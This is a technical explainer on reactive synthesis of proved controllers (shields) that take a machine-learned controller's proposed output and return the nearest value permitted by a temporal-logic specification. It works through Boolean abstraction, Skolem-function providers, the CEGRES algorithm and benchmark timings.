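# Safe controllers that correct the outputs of a machine-learned controller

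## Controllers, specifications and learned components

A controller is a program or circuit that decides, step by step, what another system does, such as which lamps a traffic signal lights or which way a drone turns. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, a formula that defines the acceptable sequences of inputs and outputs. A controller built this way satisfies its specification on every run. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, describe how to join such a controller to a machine-learned program. The learned program suggests an output value at each step, and the controller returns a permitted value close to the suggestion. They call the combination neurosymbolic reactive synthesis.

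### Why put a proved controller in front of a learned one

Controllers of this kind run without end. In every time step, the environment supplies input values and the controller responds with output values. The environment is everything the controller does not set itself, such as the weather, other vehicles or people pressing buttons. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) contrasts these controllers with programs like sorting routines, which process their input and stop.

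Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use the example of a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The only input is whether an emergency vehicle is approaching, and the outputs are the colours of the two lights. Three requirements are critical:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both lights are red whenever an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

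A real controller for that crossing does far more than this. It may coordinate with neighbouring signals, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day and the weather to keep traffic moving. The program can easily become too complex to verify, even though the critical requirements fit in three lines.

Machine learning widens that gap. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that neural networks perform better than any other method on functions that are poorly understood, but that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training or afterwards. During training, the program has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them do harm. Penalties discourage harmful actions but don't rule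 them out. Once trained, the program takes whichever action looks best on the evidence so far, which may still be unsafe. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe remarkable success alongside "occasional catastrophic failures". A program can have a high average score and still fail in this way. A proof of safety has to cover every possible sequence of inputs, including those that never came up in training, and training doesn't produce such a proof.

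One way around this is to leave the learned component unproved and place a small, proved controller between it and the world. The learned component outputs a proposed value z. The controller takes z and the current input, and outputs a value that satisfies the specification. Only the controller needs a proof, and that proof only has to cover the written requirements.

Bloem and colleagues made this argument for hardware, including purchased components whose source code the buyer never sees. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) extended it to learning programs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In their driving example, the specification contains fixed rules, such as staying in lane and stopping at red lights, while the learner handles what is hard to formalise, such as how smooth a ride a particular passenger likes. They call the protecting component a shield. Some shields give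 the learner a list of safe actions, and others replace an unsafe action with a safe one. The controller of Rodríguez and colleagues instead computes its own output, using the learned controller's proposed output as a target.

Reactive synthesis goes back to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. Shields followed from 2015 onward. Rodríguez and Sánchez extended the work to numbers in two 2023 papers. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* showed how to decide whether a suitable controller exists, and *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* then constructed such controllers. The 2024 paper added the learned controller's proposal.

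### Writing down what is acceptable

Most work in this area writes specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about an endless sequence of steps. It takes the familiar "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and adds operators for time. Three of them are enough here:

- "Always", written □, means at this step and at every later one. A water tank always holds at least one litre.
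- "Next", written ○, means at the following step. If a robot is in the kitchen now, it is in the meeting room next.
- "Eventually", written ◇, means at this step or some later one, with no deadline. The robot eventually reaches its charger.

The operators can be nested. "Always eventually at the charger" means the robot keeps returning to the charger forever, whereas "eventually always at the charger" means it goes there at some point and stays. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) recommend the first pattern for patrols and the second for systems that must settle down.

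A formula without temporal operators applies only to the first step, step 0. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the formula r holds if r is true at step 0, and ○g holds if g is true at step 1, so "r or ○g" constrains only the first two steps. Putting "always" in front extends the constraint to every step i, so that either r is true at i or g is true at i + 1.

In ordinary temporal logic, the basic statements are propositions, such as "the valve is open", which are either true or false. Many controllers work with numerical values such as speeds, temperatures and distances, so Rodríguez and Sánchez replace propositions with literals. A literal is a basic statement about values at one step, such as "y is at most x", where x is a number from the environment and y is the controller's output. Once both numbers are known, the literal is true or false, and the rest of the logic works as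 before. For example, under the specification □(y > x), the literal y > x is true if x is 4 and y is 5 at the first step. If x is then 9 and y is 7, the literal is false, and the run violates the specification whatever comes later.

Literals make synthesis harder than propositions do because the truth of a literal can depend on both the environment and the controller, whereas each proposition is set by only one of them. In the literal y ≤ x, for example, the environment sets x and thereby limits what the controller can make true. All the values in a literal must come from the same step, so no literal can require y to exceed its value at the previous step. Rodríguez and colleagues keep this restriction because comparisons across steps quickly make the existence of a controller undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether one exists.

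### Safety and liveness

A requirement is a safety property if every violation occurs within finitely many steps and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The water tank requirement is an example, because it fails as soon as the level drops below one litre. A safety property can also span several steps, as in "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", which fails as soon as a valve closes too early.

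A liveness property requires that something happens eventually, or again and again, and no finite run can violate it. TalTech's *Software Synthesis Overview of Temporal Synthesis Lecture 11* (2019) gives the example of a printer with a safety requirement that two jobs never print at once and a liveness requirement that every submitted job eventually prints. However long a job has been waiting, it might still print at the next step, so no finite record can prove that the printer has violated the liveness requirement.

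Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The drone reaches its target" is a liveness property, but "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because any violation is evident after 30 minutes. Engineers sometimes replace "eventually" with "within k steps" so that they can find a controller using only methods for safety properties. Any controller that meets the deadline also meets the original requirement.

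### Synthesis as a game

A controller must be correct for inputs that nobody can predict, so the standard approach treats the controller and its environment as two players in a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the controller responds with the outputs. The rounds go on forever, and the controller wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy fixes the controller's response in every situation, and a winning strategy wins against every possible sequence of inputs. Synthesis tries to find a winning strategy, which becomes the controller when written as a program.

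Treating the environment as an opponent means that the controller must meet its specification for every possible input, not only the likely ones. It does not imply that anyone intends harm. The environment moves first at each step, so the controller sees the current input before choosing its output, but it does not see the next input.

Winning can require planning well ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that waits for the car to go over the edge detects the violation accurately, but too late to prevent it. The controller has to brake while there is still time to stop, so it must avoid every situation from which the environment could force the car over the edge, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

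Sometimes no winning strategy exists. A specification is satisfiable if at least one run meets it, with inputs and outputs both chosen to suit. It is realisable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* shows the difference with a coffee machine, whose specification has two lines:

- If someone presses start, the machine brews for the next two cycles and then produces coffee.
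- If someone presses power off, brewing stops immediately and permanently.

This specification is satisfiable, because all its requirements can be met on any day when nobody presses the power button. It is not realisable, because someone can press start and, one cycle later, power off, and then one line requires brewing while the other forbids it. The machine could avoid this conflict only by controlling the buttons or by knowing in advance that the second press was coming. Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Program Synthesis*, count such failures as a benefit of the method, because they expose forgotten corner cases before the controller is built. Here, adding an exception for power-off to the line about brewing would probably resolve the conflict.

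Realisability is also harder to decide than satisfiability. Tripakis places satisfiability for linear temporal logic in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Realisability is in 2EXPTIME, where the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. This is one reason to limit specifications to the requirements that matter.

### The running example

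Rodríguez and colleagues use a small specification over the integers, in which the environment sets x and the controller sets y:

□[ ((x < 2) → ○(y > 1)) ∧ ((x ≥ 2) → (y ≤ x)) ]

At every step, if the input x is below 2, the next output y must exceed 1, and if x is at least 2, the current y must be at most x. Both parts are safety requirements because a violation of either happens at a definite step.

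The specification is realisable because a controller that always outputs 2 satisfies the formula for every input at every step. When the formula sets a lower bound, it requires the output to be at least 2. It sets an upper bound only when x is at least 2, so that bound is never below 2.

Other simple controllers look reasonable but fail. The table shows how two of them respond to the inputs 4, 4, 1, 0, 2, a sequence that Rodríguez and colleagues use. One controller copies its input, and the other always outputs 3.

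| Step | x | Floor from the step before | Ceiling now | Permitted y | Copying x | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none | 4 | 4 or less | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | none | 4 | 4 or less | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | none | none | any integer | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | none | 2 or more | 0, a breach | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | only 2 | 2 | 3, a breach |

The copying controller never exceeds the ceiling, so checking each step in isolation reveals no fault. It fails when two low inputs come in a row, because it ignores the floor left over from the previous step. The controller that always answers 3 fails only when x = 2, so it would pass even a million-step test if x were never 2. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the last two inputs as a trap because, after x = 0, the input x = 2 leaves only one permitted answer.

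Unlike in the example of the car near the cliff, the controller's current output cannot make a later step harder, because the floors and ceilings depend only on the inputs. The controller only needs to store whether the previous x was below 2.

Whether a controller exists can depend on a single symbol in the formula, or on which numbers the variables range over. Rodríguez and Sánchez also consider the version with "y is less than x" in place of "y is at most x". If the environment plays 0 and then 2, the controller needs an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, and there is none. This version is therefore not realisable over the integers, though it is still satisfiable, for instance by a run in which x is always 5 and y is always 2. Over the real numbers it becomes realisable again, because the controller can always answer 1.5.

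A controller that always outputs 2 is correct, but it never uses the other outputs that the specification permits. If x was 0 one step ago and is 100 now, the specification permits every integer from 2 to 100 and does not rank them. A learned component might output 60 because outputs near 60 worked well in training.

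## Synthesising a controller whose inputs and outputs are numbers

A controller for the running example is easy to find by inspection, since always outputting 2 works. Inspection is impractical for the autonomous train specification that Rodríguez and Sánchez use as a test case, which has 36 literals. Synthesis tools for temporal logic have existed for years, but they accept only propositions, and an integer input gives the environment infinitely many moves at every step.

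Rodríguez and Sánchez use a translation called Boolean abstraction, which turns a specification about numbers into one whose variables are all true or false. It works because numbers affect the specification only through the literals. Three literals have at most eight combinations of truth values at any step, however many values x and y can take.

### From literals to propositions

The running example was

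□[ ((x < 2) → ○(y > 1)) ∧ ((x ≥ 2) → (y ≤ x)) ]

The translation starts by replacing each literal with a new proposition. Let s₀ stand for x < 2, s₁ for y > 1 and s₂ for y ≤ x. The literal x ≥ 2 is the negation of x < 2, so it becomes ¬s₀. The result is

□[ (s₀ → ○s₁) ∧ (¬s₀ → s₂) ]

An ordinary synthesis tool can process this formula, but its answer would be useless because the controller now sets all three propositions and nothing connects them. The controller can satisfy the formula by making s₁ and s₂ true at every step, even though when x is 0, no integer y is both above 1 and at most x. The same strategy would also appear to satisfy the version with y < x, which no controller can satisfy over the integers. The translation must therefore also specify which combinations of truth values are possible and how far the environment's input determines this.

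A choice is an assignment of true or false to every literal at one step. Writing lᵢ for the literal behind sᵢ, Rodríguez and colleagues describe a choice c by the formula

f_c(x, y) = ⋀ lᵢ (for every sᵢ that c makes true) ∧ ⋀ ¬lᵢ (for every sᵢ that c makes false)

The big ∧ joins all the listed statements with "and". The running example has eight choices, and simple arithmetic shows when each is possible.

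| Choice | x < 2 | y > 1 | y ≤ x | Outputs that produce it | Inputs that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | true | true | true | none | none |
| c₁ | true | true | false | y ≥ 2 | x ≤ 1 |
| c₂ | true | false | true | y ≤ x | x ≤ 1 |
| c₃ | true | false | false | x < y ≤ 1 | x ≤ 0 |
| c₄ | false | true | true | 2 ≤ y ≤ x | x ≥ 2 |
| c₅ | false | true | false | y > x | x ≥ 2 |
| c₆ | false | false | true | y ≤ 1 | x ≥ 2 |
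| c₇ | false | false | false | none | none |

The environment's input decides which choices remain open. The set of choices that an input leaves open is called a reaction. An input x leaves open exactly the reaction r if it satisfies

f_r(x) = ⋀ ∃y f_c(x, y) (for every c in r) ∧ ⋀ ∀y ¬f_c(x, y) (for every c not in r)

In words, some output produces each choice in r, and no output produces any other choice. A reaction is valid if at least one input satisfies its formula. The last column of the table yields three valid reactions:

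- x ≥ 2 leaves c₄, c₅ and c₆.
- x = 1 leaves c₁ and c₂.
- x ≤ 0 leaves c₁, c₂ and c₃.

Every integer belongs to exactly one of these classes. The input 1 forms a class of its own because c₃ requires an integer greater than x and at most 1, and no such integer exists when x is 1.

The three classes can be reduced to two. In *Adaptive Reactive Synthesis for LTL and LTLf Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2024) point out that a competent opponent would never play x ≤ 0. Such an input places the same requirement on the next step as x = 1 but gives the controller one more option, so a controller that can handle x = 1 can handle lower inputs in the same way. That leaves one class for x < 2, with the choices c₁ and c₂, and one for x ≥ 2.

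### Adding the reactions to the formula

The translation now gives the environment a proposition for each class, e₀ for x < 2 and e₁ for x ≥ 2, and requires exactly one of them to be true at each step. It then adds the formula

□[ (e₀ → (c₁ ∨ c₂)) ∧ (e₁ → (c₄ ∨ c₅ ∨ c₆)) ]

Here c₁ abbreviates s₀ ∧ s₁ ∧ ¬s₂, and so on for the others. (The formula that Rodríguez and colleagues print repeats c₅ and omits c₄, which must be a slip because the controller they later use picks c₄.) The environment now chooses a class instead of a number, and the controller chooses from that class's list instead of setting the propositions freely.

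Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that the new specification is realisable exactly when the original is. Their method needs an algorithm that can decide statements about numbers of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". Such algorithms exist for integers with addition and comparison, and for real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison. The translation also keeps the type of the specification, so the faster tools for safety specifications still work after translation.

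The version with y < x illustrates the effect of the extra formula. Over the integers, x = 2 forms its own class, in which s₁ and s₂ cannot both be true, but a low input followed by 2 requires both to be true. This class disappears over the real numbers, so the translation reproduces both results from the previous section.

### The three parts of the controller

A standard synthesis tool can now produce the Boolean controller, the finite-state machine that picks a choice at each step. For the running example, Rodríguez and colleagues used Strix, which returned a controller that picks c₁ when the class is e₀ and c₄ when it is e₁. This controller needs no memory because both choices make y > 1 true, so the output respects the floor whether or not the previous input imposed one. Other correct controllers use memory. For example, when x is 1, a controller could pick c₂ as long as the previous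 input was at least 2.

The Boolean controller cannot read or output a number, so two further parts surround it:

- The partitioner takes the input x and returns its class, meaning the e whose reaction formula x satisfies.
- The provider takes the input x and the choice c and returns an output value. It is a function β such that f_c(x, β(x, c)) is true whenever c belongs to the reaction for x.

With the inputs 4, 4, 1, 0, 2 from the previous section, the parts work together as follows.

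| Step | x | Class | Choice | Outputs the provider may return | Outputs the specification permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | e₁ | c₄ | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 or less |
| 2 | 4 | e₁ | c₄ | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 or less |
| 3 | 1 | e₀ | c₁ | 2 or more | any integer |
| 4 | 0 | e₀ | c₁ | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 5 | 2 | e₁ | c₄ | only 2 | only 2 |

With this Boolean controller, the output must satisfy 2 ≤ y ≤ x when x ≥ 2, and y ≥ 2 otherwise. At the first three steps, this is stricter than the specification, because the Boolean controller makes one choice and rules out the outputs that belong to the others.

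The correctness theorem states that if the Boolean controller satisfies the Boolean specification on every run, and the partitioner and provider meet their definitions, then the combination satisfies the original specification on every run. The proof takes an arbitrary run of the combined controller and compares it with what happened inside:

1. Replace every input with its class and every output with the choice behind it. The result is a run of the Boolean controller, so it satisfies the Boolean specification, including the added formula.
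2. Because of the added formula, each choice belongs to the reaction for the current input. An output that produces the choice therefore exists, and the provider returns one.
3. At every step, each literal now has the same truth value as the proposition that replaced it.
4. "Always", "next" and the other operators depend only on truth values. Working up from the literals to the whole formula, the two specifications agree on every part at every step. The Boolean one holds, so the original holds too.

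The proof requires only that the provider's output give every literal the chosen truth value. It holds whether the provider returns 2, 3 or 4 at the first step. This freedom later lets a learned component's proposal influence the output.

### Solving at every step, or in advance

Rodríguez and Sánchez's first provider uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula about numbers or other data. At each step, the provider inserts the current input into f_c and passes the result to the solver. When x is 4 and the choice is c₄, the solver must find a y with y > 1 and y ≤ 4. A solution always exists if the abstraction is correct. Engineers can also add or remove preferences, such as a preference for the smallest permitted value, while the controller is running, without repeating the synthesis.

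Later in 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues listed three problems with this design. A solver with limited time and memory may not finish. It may return different values for the same formula on different occasions. Calling it at every step is also slow, which matters on the small processors inside vehicles and machines.

They replaced the solver with Skolem functions, which a tool computes before the controller starts running. For a reaction r and one of its choices c, the abstraction establishes that

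∀x ∃y ( f_r(x) → f_c(x, y) )

This means that every input in the class has a suitable output. A Skolem function h turns that statement into a recipe, so that f_r(x) → f_c(x, h(x)) holds for every x. Under the specification □(y > x), for example, h(x) = x + 1 is a Skolem function. For the running example, a tool called AEval produced two functions:

- For e₁ and c₄, h(x) is 2 if x ≥ 2, and otherwise 0.
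- For e₀ and c₁, h(x) is 0 if x ≥ 2, x + 1 if x is below 2 but above 1, and otherwise 2.

Most of these branches never run. The controller calls the first function only when x is at least 2 and the second only when x is below 2, and no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. Both functions therefore always return 2, so the construction produces the same controller that one could find by inspection.

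The functions become ordinary compiled code, and the same sequence of inputs always produces the same outputs. To measure how much the solver's answers varied, Rodríguez and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, 400 of which allowed more than one answer. In those 400 steps, it returned the value 2 in 380 steps, 3 in 17, 4 in two and 5 in one. All these values were permitted, so the variation isn't a safety problem, but it does make a fault harder to reproduce.

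Skolem functions are less widely available than solvers. AEval handles only linear arithmetic, and Rodríguez and Sánchez suspect that for some kinds of data one can decide whether a controller exists but can't compute a provider in advance.

The speed comparison used the running example with 100,000 repetitions on a laptop. These are the average times per step:

| Part | With a solver | With Skolem functions |
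|---|---|---|
| Partitioner | 28 ms | 28 ms |
| Boolean controller | 2.47 µs | 2.47 µs |
| Provider | 169 µs | 2.9 µs |

The provider became more than 50 times faster, and the gain was similar on larger specifications. But the partitioner takes 28 milliseconds, so a complete step became only about 0.6% faster. The prototype's partitioner goes through the list of reaction formulas until one fits, and Rodríguez and colleagues say that it would be easy to optimise. That is plausible for arithmetic, where quantifier elimination can rewrite each reaction formula in advance without "there is" and "for all", leaving plain comparisons such as x ≥ 2. Still, only the provider is fast in the published measurements. Rodríguez and Sánchez write that no step of their benchmarks took more than 1 millisecond in total, which conflicts with the 10 to 30 milliseconds they list for the partitioner alone.

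### Why more literals cost so much

Building the controller takes far longer than running it. With n literals there are 2ⁿ choices, and a reaction is a set of choices, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) candidate reactions. The running example has 8 choices and 256 candidates, of which three are valid. The simplest form of the method tests every candidate with the solver. Rodríguez and Sánchez also give a faster search that skips most candidates by using a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false problems.

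Rodríguez and Sánchez measured the growth on an artificial specification to which they added one literal at a time.

| Literals | Candidate reactions | Solver queries | Input classes found | Time for the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 s |
| 3 | 256 | 53 | 3 | 1.15 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 625 | 3 | 14.5 s |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 2,707 | 11 | 59.6 s |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9,042 | 24 | 378 s |
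| 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 12,290 | 45 | 3,008 s |

The faster search avoids almost all the candidates, and even so each extra literal multiplied the time by between four and thirteen.

Specifications with many more literals are feasible only if the literals split into clusters that share no variables, because the method can then handle each cluster separately and combine the results. This explains why, among the six benchmarks modelled on industrial systems, a lift specification with 16 literals took 34 seconds to preprocess, while one for a USB device with only 8 took 346 seconds. The lift's largest cluster has seven literals about a single variable. The USB specification has a cluster of five literals about three variables, which alone took 342 seconds.

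Rodríguez and colleagues report preprocessing times on six benchmarks, ranging from 0.09 seconds for a charging system with two literals to 9,219 seconds (more than two and a half hours) for the train. The lowest figure appears to leave out Boolean synthesis, for which the earlier paper lists 4.34 seconds on the same benchmark. For the train, two clusters account for about 95% of the time. Synthesising the train's Boolean controller took only 5 seconds, so nearly all the time was spent finding the reactions.

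### Avoiding the full list of reactions

Finding these reactions takes a lot of computation, and most of them may never matter to the finished controller. *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2025) introduced an algorithm called CEGRES that finds only the restrictions it needs. It starts with the naive translation, uses a synthesis tool to find a strategy, and checks whether the strategy is possible with actual numbers. If it isn't, CEGRES adds a restriction that excludes the impossible move and tries again.

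In the running example, the environment controls the proposition for x < 2, because that literal contains only the environment's variable, and the controller sets the other two. Suppose the tool's first strategy makes y > 1 and y ≤ x true at every step. For each move in the strategy, CEGRES checks whether every input that fits the move has a suitable output. The check fails for x < 2, so CEGRES works out that both literals can be true only when x ≥ 2 and adds this as a rule. In the next round, the tool might keep the same choice for x ≥ 2 and switch to y > 1 and y > x for lower inputs. Every move would then pass, and the search would end after adding one rule, without having to list the reactions.

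For specifications of the kind discussed so far, Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with the right verdict. In their tests on 25 specifications and parts of specifications, CEGRES took 2 seconds on the full train specification and 1 second on each of the others. The older method ran out of time after 12 hours on eight. Those time-outs overstate the difference somewhat, because they occurred on whole specifications. For example, the older method timed out on the whole USB specification but had finished in 346 seconds when it was split into its two clusters. But the gap is also wide on single parts. One part of the train specification with 12 literals took the older method 6,571 seconds and CEGRES 1 second.

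### Comparing values across time

The rule that a literal cannot mix values from different steps is a serious restriction for physical systems. A controller can store whether x was below 2 at an earlier step, because that is a truth value, but it cannot store x itself. The specification therefore cannot contain a law of motion, such as "the speed changes by at most 30 per step". Without such a law, the synthesis has to allow for a car's speed being 10 at one step and 500 at the next.

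This can make a sensible specification unrealisable. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, if x is negative now, the next y must be at least the next x, and if x is zero or more now, y must be below x. The environment wins by playing −1 and then 1, because y would then have to be both at least 1 and below 1. If x can only fall, that sequence cannot occur, and a controller exists. Expressing "x can only fall" requires comparing x with its previous value.

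Adding an operator for previous values makes realisability undecidable in general. Researchers have either rewritten the specification so that it doesn't need the operator or accepted an algorithm that may not finish.

#### Rewriting known dynamics

Kim and colleagues take the first route for robots. In their example, a robot moves along a line, with x as its position and a as the step it takes, so the next position is x + a. The line is divided into finitely many regions, and after visiting a region the robot must stay out of it for a fixed number of steps. The natural way to state the dynamics is "x equals the previous x plus the previous a", which uses the forbidden operator. The authors replace it with one assumption for each region r:

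□[ ((x + a) ∈ r) → ○(x ∈ r) ]

If the robot's current position plus its current movement falls in region r, the robot is in region r at the next time step. Each literal now uses values from only one time step, and the "next" operator connects them. For example, if a region covers positions 10 to 20, a robot at 8 that moves by 5 will be in that region at the next time step. The assumption doesn't fix the robot's position at exactly 13, but the requirement is only about regions.

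Kim and colleagues call the specifications that allow this rewriting the anticipation fragment, and realisability is decidable for all of them. Their proof sketch relies on two conditions. The first is that the variable's next value must be a computable function of current values. The second is that the variable must appear in literals without other variables, so v < 10 is allowed but v < v′, where v′ is a second such variable, is not. Other inputs, such as a wind sensor reading, can remain unpredictable. Kim and colleagues expect that the second condition can be relaxed but leave that open. The first is harder to avoid, since someone has to know the robot's dynamics and write them down correctly.

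#### Searching without a promise to finish

CEGRES also has a version for the full logic, which allows previous values. It replaces each previous value with a new variable that the environment controls. This gives the environment too much power, because it can supply a "previous" value that never occurred. If the controller wins anyway, the original specification is realisable and the search ends. If the environment wins, the algorithm checks whether the environment's strategy ever uses a false previous value. If it never does, the specification is unrealisable. Otherwise, the algorithm adds a rule against that kind of false value and starts another round.

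One of the paper's examples assumes that x always stays below 10 and requires each x, from the second step on, to be less than the y of the step before. A controller that always outputs 11 meets this requirement. But if y′ replaces the previous y, the environment can set both x and y′ to 9 forever, whatever the controller does, and the specification looks unrealisable. The missing rule is that if y′ is below 10 at the next step, then y is below 10 now. This holds in every real run because the next y′ is the current y. With the rule in place, an output of 11 forces the next y′ to be at least 10, which is more than any allowed x, so the controller meets the requirement. Rodríguez and colleagues call such rules reactive tautologies.

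The algorithm can run forever, because it may never run out of new rules. It always stops if the variables have a limited range, as 32-bit integers do, because then only finitely many different rules exist. On 52 benchmarks written for a more restricted logic than the one it handles, it solved 20 within the 20-minute limit. The four tools designed for that restricted logic were usually faster, but none of them could solve three of those 20, and they cannot express a fourth. Finding the right rules is the main difficulty. On five further specifications, the search took between 1 and 84 seconds unaided, and 1 or 2 seconds when the key rules were supplied by hand.

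When the numbers have a limited range, a cruder alternative is to give every possible value its own proposition and use an ordinary synthesis tool. An 8-bit number then needs 256 propositions. The paper compares the two approaches on a water tank whose level has to change by a varying amount at each step without leaving its limits. With an upper limit of 10, the cruder approach timed out and CEGRES took 1,926 seconds. CEGRES took 17 seconds with a limit of 1,000 and 13 seconds with a limit of 100,000. A bigger tank is easier because the level is rarely near a limit, so one rule covers most situations. According to the paper, other problems may not get easier in this way.

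### What the 2026 tools change

The correctness theorem requires only that the Boolean controller satisfies the Boolean specification, so any better tool can replace Strix. Two such tools appeared in the first half of 2026.

In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) present a conventional synthesis tool that uses machine learning to choose which part of the game to explore first. A bad choice can slow the tool down but cannot produce a wrong controller, because an exact algorithm still solves the game. They tested it on the 1,585 specifications of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, allowing 30 minutes for each. SemML 2.0 determined whether a controller could meet the specification in 1,412 cases, compared with 1,346 for Strix. It produced a circuit or a proof of impossibility in 1,375 cases, compared with 1,330 for Strix. On the harder cases, it was about two and a half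 times as fast as Strix on average.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) replaces the game with a large language model, which reads the specification, reasons about it and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite system, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a run that violates the specification. If it returns a run, the language model uses it to try again. If the language model concludes that the specification is unrealisable, it writes a winning strategy for the environment, and the model checker tests that strategy.

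With GPT-5.5, this procedure solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of correction. The best conventional tool in the 2025 competition solved 1,297. The comparison did not include SemML 2.0, which solved 1,375. Including it would have roughly halved GPT-5.5's lead after correction, although the time limits and machines differed. GPT-5.5's result depended mostly on extended reasoning, since it solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off.

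A circuit that passes the model checker is as trustworthy as one from a synthesis algorithm and can serve as the Boolean controller in the same way. However, the language model is not complete. Given enough time and memory, a synthesis algorithm will either find a circuit that meets the specification or prove that none exists, whereas repeated failures by a language model don't prove that none exists.

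Neither tool would have helped much with the older way of handling numbers, because they speed up only the Boolean step, which took 5 of the train's 9,219 seconds. They should help CEGRES more, because it has removed most of the other work and calls the Boolean tool again in every round. CEGRES also needs the environment's winning strategy whenever a round ends in "unrealisable", and SemML 2.0 can now supply one efficiently. Křetínský and colleagues point out that successive rounds differ only slightly, so a tool that reused its earlier results could save much of the work, but they have not built one yet.

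## Taking a proposed value and returning the nearest permitted one

With the two functions that AEval produced for the running example, the controller outputs 2 at every step, even where the picked choice also allows 3 or 4. For a vehicle or a machine, the difference between these values may be large. Since the controller can output any value the choice allows, Rodríguez and colleagues let it take into account a proposal z from outside, such as the output of a learned component.

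### Adding the proposal to the provider

An output fits a choice if it gives every literal the truth value that the choice assigns to it. Let ψ(x, y) stand for f_r(x) → f_c(x, y), the condition behind the basic provider's Skolem functions. For inputs in the class r, it means that y fits the choice c. The adaptive provider receives z as well as x, and its output has to meet an extra condition ψ⁺, the adaptive constraint:

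∀x ∀z ∃y [ ψ(x, y) ∧ ψ⁺(x, z, y) ]

If this formula is true, there is a Skolem function h(x, z) that returns a suitable y for every input and proposal. Its outputs always fit the choice, because a value that makes both halves of an "and" true makes the first half true. The constraint can therefore only narrow down the fitting outputs.

For example, suppose ψ is y > x over the natural numbers and the constraint is "y is at least z and at least 100". Then h(x, z) = max(x + 1, z, 100) is a Skolem function. If x is 3, a proposal of z = 250 gives 250 and a proposal of z = 20 gives 100.

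Each pair of an input class and a choice has its own constraint and function. The running example uses only two pairs, e₀ with c₁ and e₁ with c₄. To use a different preference, an engineer computes new functions for the provider and leaves the partitioner and the Boolean controller unchanged.

### What "closest" means

To return the fitting output closest to the proposal, the provider uses this constraint:

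∀w [ ψ(x, w) → |y − z| ≤ |w − z| ]

In words, y is at most as far from z as any other fitting output w.

The "at most" is essential because y is itself one of the values that w ranges over, and |y − z| is never smaller than itself. The lemma about closest values in the 2024 paper has < in place of ≤, which no output can satisfy. This must be a misprint, since the proposition that follows the lemma has ≤. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same construction to shields, also has ≤ in the lemma but uses < in a worked example. The formula in that example is a preference that a solver may drop if it can't be met, so a program with this mistake would return some permitted output, not necessarily the closest, without an error message.

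Over the integers, a closest fitting output always exists:

1. The abstraction guarantees that at least one output fits. Take any such output and let d be its distance from z.
2. Only 2d + 1 integers lie within distance d of z.
3. Check z first, then z − 1 and z + 1, then z − 2 and z + 2, and so on. The search finds a fitting output by distance d at the latest, and the first one it finds is a closest one.

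The argument works even if the fitting outputs have gaps between them. It also shows why a proposal that fits comes back unchanged: its distance from itself is 0, and no other integer is at distance 0. (The search is only a proof device. The finished controller evaluates a formula, so a proposal that is a million units off takes no more steps than one that is a single unit off.)

### Turning the constraint into a function

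The closeness constraint puts "for all w" inside "there is a y", but AEval only accepts formulas in which every "for all" comes first, then every "there is", then a part with no quantifiers. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore first use quantifier elimination to rewrite the constraint as an equivalent formula without quantifiers.

The choice c₄ shows how it works. The fitting outputs are those from 2 to x, so the constraint is that |y − z| ≤ |w − z| for every w from 2 to x. It's enough to check the w nearest to z, and there are three cases:

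- If z is below 2, the nearest w is 2, and the constraint becomes |y − z| ≤ 2 − z.
- If z is between 2 and x, the nearest w is z itself, and the constraint becomes y = z.
- If z is above x, the nearest w is x, and the constraint becomes |y − z| ≤ z − x.

The variable w has disappeared. Since y must also lie between 2 and x, each case leaves exactly one output, namely 2, z or x. The resulting function is

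h(x, z) = max(2, min(x, z))

For c₁, where every output from 2 upwards fits, the same steps give h(x, z) = max(2, z).

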